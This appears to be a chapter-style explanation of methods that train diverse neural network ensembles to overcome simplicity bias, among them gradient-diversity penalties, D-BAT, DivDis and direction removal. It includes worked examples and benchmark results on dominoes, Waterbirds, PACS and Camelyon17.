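Shah and colleagues tested plain ensembles on two synthetic datasets. In the first, all 50 coordinates were 5-slab features, so none was simpler than the rest. The training set was small enough that a single network overfitted and got about 75% of test examples right. Networks with different starting weights relied on different coordinates, so they made different mistakes. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. If these are percentage points, the ensembles reached about 90% and 95%, which is what a majority vote would achieve if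 each network were right 75% of the time, independently of the others.

The second dataset was the noisy one described earlier, in which the linear feature is right 75% of the time and the 7-slab features are always right. Every network relied on the linear feature, so they all misclassified the same examples, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy.

When the features are equally simple, the starting weights can determine which one a network learns. But a linear feature's gradient points the same way from almost any starting point, so a new random seed rarely changes the outcome. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles used in practice gain accuracy by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape.

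### Penalising aligned gradients

One remedy is to train all the networks at once and make similarity costly. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used the loss

Σᵢ (classification loss of model i) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ)·∇gⱼ(hₖ),

where hₖ is the k-th training input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum makes every model fit the labels. The second compares each pair of models through their input gradients. A model's input gradient ∇g lists how fast its highest class score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Inputs that the model ignores have a gradient of zero.

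Suppose a domino image consists of two numbers, d for the digit and v for the vehicle, and both equal the label in training. The table compares three pairs of models on a positive example.

| First model's score | Second model's score | Input gradients | Penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 2d | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 4 |
| d + v | d + v | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2d | 2v | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 |

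All six models give the example a score of 2, so they have the same classification loss. The penalty is lowest for the last pair, in which the two models use different features.

Penalising similar weights would be less effective, because two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. Input gradients depend only on the function. They also indicate what a model will predict away from the training data. For an input h near a training input hₖ,

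g(h) ≈ g(hₖ) + (h − hₖ)·∇g(hₖ).

The classification loss makes g(hₖ) similar for every model, so any disagreement about h has to come from the gradients.

Teney and colleagues first tried training the models one after another, but training them in parallel worked better. In sequential training on the images described below, each new model tended to use a different pixel of the same digit, so it satisfied the penalty without learning a new feature.

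### Collages with four features

To test the method, Teney and colleagues extended the domino images to collages of four blocks. Each block showed one of two classes from a different dataset: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), pullovers and coats (Fashion-MNIST), or cars and trucks (CIFAR-10). In training, all four blocks matched the label. In each of the four test sets, only one block matched the label, and the other three showed random classes.

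The researchers converted the images to greyscale, shrank them by a factor of four, and trained small fully connected networks on the pixels. Because such networks can't classify every block well, the researchers estimated an upper bound on accuracy for each block by training on data in which only that block was informative. The table gives these upper bounds, followed by the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set.

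| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 32 models with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 models with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
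| 96 models with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used only the MNIST digit. Two penalties on the size of the input gradients did no better than spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores described earlier. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 helped slightly. In every collection of 32 models trained with the gradient penalty, each of the four blocks was used by some of the models.

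The figures in each row usually come from four different models, because a model that did well on one test set was typically near 50% on the others. Among the 96 models, the best for each test set achieved 92% of the possible improvement over guessing on MNIST, 87% on SVHN, 79% on Fashion-MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10. Picking the best of many models inflates these figures only a little, because each test set had 10,240 images and the best of 96 models guessing independently would score about 51%.

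The need for so many models suggests that the penalty is an inefficient way to find new features. Even in large collections, more models used the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST blocks than the other two. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, tried the penalty with only two models, on dominoes made of two digits, and found little improvement unless the models became less accurate on ordinary test images. They point out that two networks can have gradients at right angles and still encode the same information, for example if one reads the left side of a digit and the other reads the right side. A larger collection may help because the models run out of these easy ways to differ.

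### Modest gains on photographs

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on photographs, using small classifiers on top of a frozen pretrained network. One test used the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, in which each of six activities appears in one kind of place during training and another in testing. For example, climbers are on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images. The table gives accuracy for collections of 64 models.

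| Training | Average model | Ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The gradient penalty helped, but its best model was hardly better than one trained with spectral decoupling, which had failed on the collages. The best model trained with a penalty on the size of the gradients also reached 67.0% accuracy. The gradient penalty can shrink gradients as well as turn them in different directions, so some of its benefit may come from making the models smoother.

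The second test used PACS, a set of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The best model's accuracy, averaged over the four choices, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. They then took the models that had done best on paintings and used them to detect horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Their AUC was 79.7 out of 100 with the penalty and 74.6 without it, so the gain on paintings didn't come only from picking a lucky model.

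Pagliardini and colleagues note that classifiers trained on top of a shared, frozen network cannot recover a feature if simplicity bias has already removed it from that network.

### Demanding different answers on unlabelled images

Pagliardini and colleagues instead require the networks to give different answers. Their method, D-BAT, needs extra images in which the features occur in new combinations, but these images don't need labels.

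D-BAT trains a first network normally. It then trains a second network on the same labelled images, adding a penalty for agreeing with the first one on the unlabelled images. If the first network gives class 1 a probability of p and the second gives it q, the penalty is α times

A = −ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each network's answer were sampled from its predicted probabilities. Suppose the first network assigns a probability of 99% to class 1 for an unlabelled image. A is 3.9 if the second network also assigns 99% to class 1, and 0.02 if it assigns 99% to the other class.

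Suppose the first network follows the digit on the original dominoes, and the unlabelled images include a 0 above a truck. The first network classifies this image as "0 and car", so the second can disagree only by answering "1 and truck". It can do this by following the photograph, which also gives the right answer on every training image. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, with two binary features that are mismatched in every unlabelled example, the best second model uses only the feature that the first one ignored.

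In practice, the unlabelled images may also include matched pairs like those in training. On these images, but not on mismatched ones, the classification loss opposes the penalty, because it favours the right answer and the penalty favours a wrong one. A small α can limit the penalty's effect on matched images. Suppose half of the unlabelled images are matched, the first network is certain of its answers, and α is 0.1. If each training step uses one labelled and one unlabelled image, the combined loss on matched images is lowest when the second network gives the correct class a probability of about 95%.

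This also explains why D-BAT can train its networks one after another, which Teney and colleagues could not do with theirs. Switching to another pixel of the digit changes a network's gradients but not its answers, so it doesn't reduce D-BAT's penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both networks at once was less stable. On a two-dimensional example, simultaneous training missed the simplest model and produced two that were still relatively simple but more complex than those from sequential training.

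### The unlabelled images have to be the right ones

The researchers tested D-BAT with two sources of unlabelled images. The first was the same kind of data as the test set, in which the simple feature was random. The second used classes that didn't appear in training or testing, such as digits above frogs and cats instead of above cars and trucks. The table shows accuracy when only the complex feature predicted the label.

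| Simple and complex feature | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a digit | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The coloured digits had ten classes in the first setting and five in the second, where standard training reached 27.1%. Disagreeing with the first network rules out only one of several classes, which makes the digits a harder test of the idea in one respect, but the second network still learned to use shape.

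On the original dominoes, most of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled images showed other objects. The second network can satisfy both parts of its loss with a rule such as "predict the digit's class if the photograph shows a vehicle, and the other class otherwise". To use this rule, the network must tell vehicles from animals but doesn't have to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature. Larger networks can find such a rule more easily, so they use a smaller α for them.

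The same problem prevents D-BAT from generating its own unlabelled data. For points in a plane, the researchers could search near each training example for points where the two networks disagreed. For images, they say the same search would usually find a tiny adversarial perturbation, which makes the networks disagree without requiring them to use different features.

### Disagreement or independence?

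Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a similar method, DivDis, at about the same time. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Every head has to fit the labelled data, while their answers on the unlabelled data should be statistically independent. For two heads with answers a and b, the penalty is the mutual information

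I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is zero when knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A second penalty keeps the overall share of each class close to a chosen value. Without it, a head could make its answers independent by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

The two penalties can favour different pairs of models. The table gives the disagreement rate and the mutual information, in bits, between a head that follows the digit and each of three possible second heads. The two digits are equally common, and so are the two kinds of photograph.

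| Second head's rule | All four combinations equally common | Only mismatched combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 0% disagreement; 1 bit | 0% disagreement; 1 bit |
| Follow the photograph | 50% disagreement; 0 bits | 100% disagreement; 1 bit |
| Contradict the digit | 100% disagreement; 1 bit | 100% disagreement; 1 bit |

Lee and colleagues object to rewarding disagreement because a head that always contradicts another uses the same feature as the other. In the middle column, mutual information correctly favours the head that follows the photograph, while disagreement alone favours the one that contradicts the digit. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information because of cases like the last column, where every unlabelled image is mismatched. The head that follows the photograph then always gives the opposite answer to the first head, so it scores no better on mutual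 information than a copy of the first head would.

Each objection is correct for one mix of unlabelled images, so the choice depends on how often the features agree in those images, which the user may not know. The labelled data reduces the problem for D-BAT, because a network that always predicted the opposite of what the digit indicates would misclassify every training image.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the original dominoes, using unlabelled images in which the digit and the photograph were unrelated. One of the two heads reached more than 75% accuracy on such images. Standard training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice all stayed near 50% when the features always agreed in training. Group DRO and Just Train Twice had no mismatched training images to emphasise.

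They also trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. With two networks or heads per method, worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble, choosing the better member with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row shows that extra labels help little when neither candidate relies on the bird. The second row may understate how well the gradient penalty can work, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96 models. DivDis also had unlabelled images with mismatched backgrounds, which the gradient penalty doesn't use.

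Both methods improved accuracy on Camelyon17, a dataset that tests tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital. A single network with standard training reached 80.3%. With unlabelled images from a hospital used in neither training nor testing, D-BAT reached 88.8% and DivDis 90.4%. It is less clear here that new features explain the gain. D-BAT worked best with α set to one in a million, where an unlabelled image influences the second network's score at most a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified labelled image does.

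### Removing what the first network used

Morwani and colleagues proposed removing the input directions that a first network emphasises most, training a second network on what remains, as in their image experiments described earlier, and then using the two networks together. This method needs neither unlabelled images nor a diversity penalty. For the family of datasets covered by their theorem, where the first network uses only the linear coordinate, they prove that the second depends only on the other coordinates.

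On image datasets, they measured how much the two networks' mistakes differed:

mistake diversity = 1 − (examples both get wrong) / (examples the more accurate one gets wrong).

The value is 0% when the second network repeats every mistake of the more accurate one and 100% when they share no mistakes. The researchers also measured the correlation between the networks' scores within each class. The networks were again small ones on top of a frozen ResNet-50.

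| Dataset | Mistake diversity, independent → directions removed | Correlation of scores, independent → directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9% → 21.2% | 99.9% → 90.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6% → 11.4% | 99.3% → 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% → 14.5% | 99.7% → 93.8% |
| Dominoes | 0.0% → 5.6% | 99.8% → 78.7% |

Independently trained networks were nearly identical. Removing the main directions made them more different, but they still shared most of their mistakes. The domino figure for mistakes is unreliable because the networks made so few of them, and its standard deviation was larger than the figure.

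Averaging the two networks' scores made predictions much more robust to random noise than averaging two independent networks did. The researchers added this noise to the ResNet-50's output, not to the photographs. The remaining directions may contain traces of the same visual cue, as they probably did on the dominoes, so the second network may not have learned a new feature in the everyday sense.

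### Choosing among the candidates

None of these methods can identify the intended feature. A model that recognises activities by place and another that recognises them by posture may fit the same training images equally well. As Teney and colleagues point out, the same images and labels could have come from a place-recognition task. Held-out images from the same source don't help, because both models give the same answers on them.

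Teney and colleagues accept the objection that these methods only move the hard part of the problem from training to selection, but they consider this an advantage. Other methods need extra information during training, such as a label for the source of each image, whereas a finished set of candidate models can be tested with whatever information is available. However, the results they report assume perfect selection, because they chose the model that did best on the test data. For the activity dataset, they also used test data to set the strength of the penalty, and say they found no other reliable way to tune it. Their figures are better read as the accuracy available in a set of models than as the accuracy a user would get.

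The number of labels needed to choose a good model depends on the number of candidates. Suppose that one of 96 models classifies cars and trucks with 61.7% accuracy and the other 95 guess independently. On 100 labelled images, the best of these 95 would score about 62% by chance, so the useful model might not stand out.

With only two heads, the choice is much easier. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree and ask for labels only for the top few, since images on which the heads agree can't help to choose between them. They used 16 labels by default, but on the dominoes a single label was enough. In tests on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the two features always agreed, DivDis with four labels beat two alternatives with 128. One alternative added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to refit the last layer.

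Those results suggest that finding the candidates first can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but DivDis also had many unlabelled images in which the features sometimes disagreed. DivDis isn't always better when more labels are available. On the standard version of CelebA, where the features already disagree on some training images, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

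A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. On the dominoes, Lee and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a head's answer. One head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so anyone who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could pick the second. This is harder when the features overlap, as colour and shape do in a picture of a swan.

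Averaging all the candidates avoids having to choose one, but the result can still be wrong. Suppose one network relies on the digit and gives "car" a probability of 99%, while another relies on the photograph and gives it 20%. The average is about 60%, so the ensemble still predicts "car", but with much less confidence. That lower confidence can help detect unusual inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images of other objects. Plain ensembles gave many of these images a probability above 90% for some class, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT were below 70%. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the five training classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.
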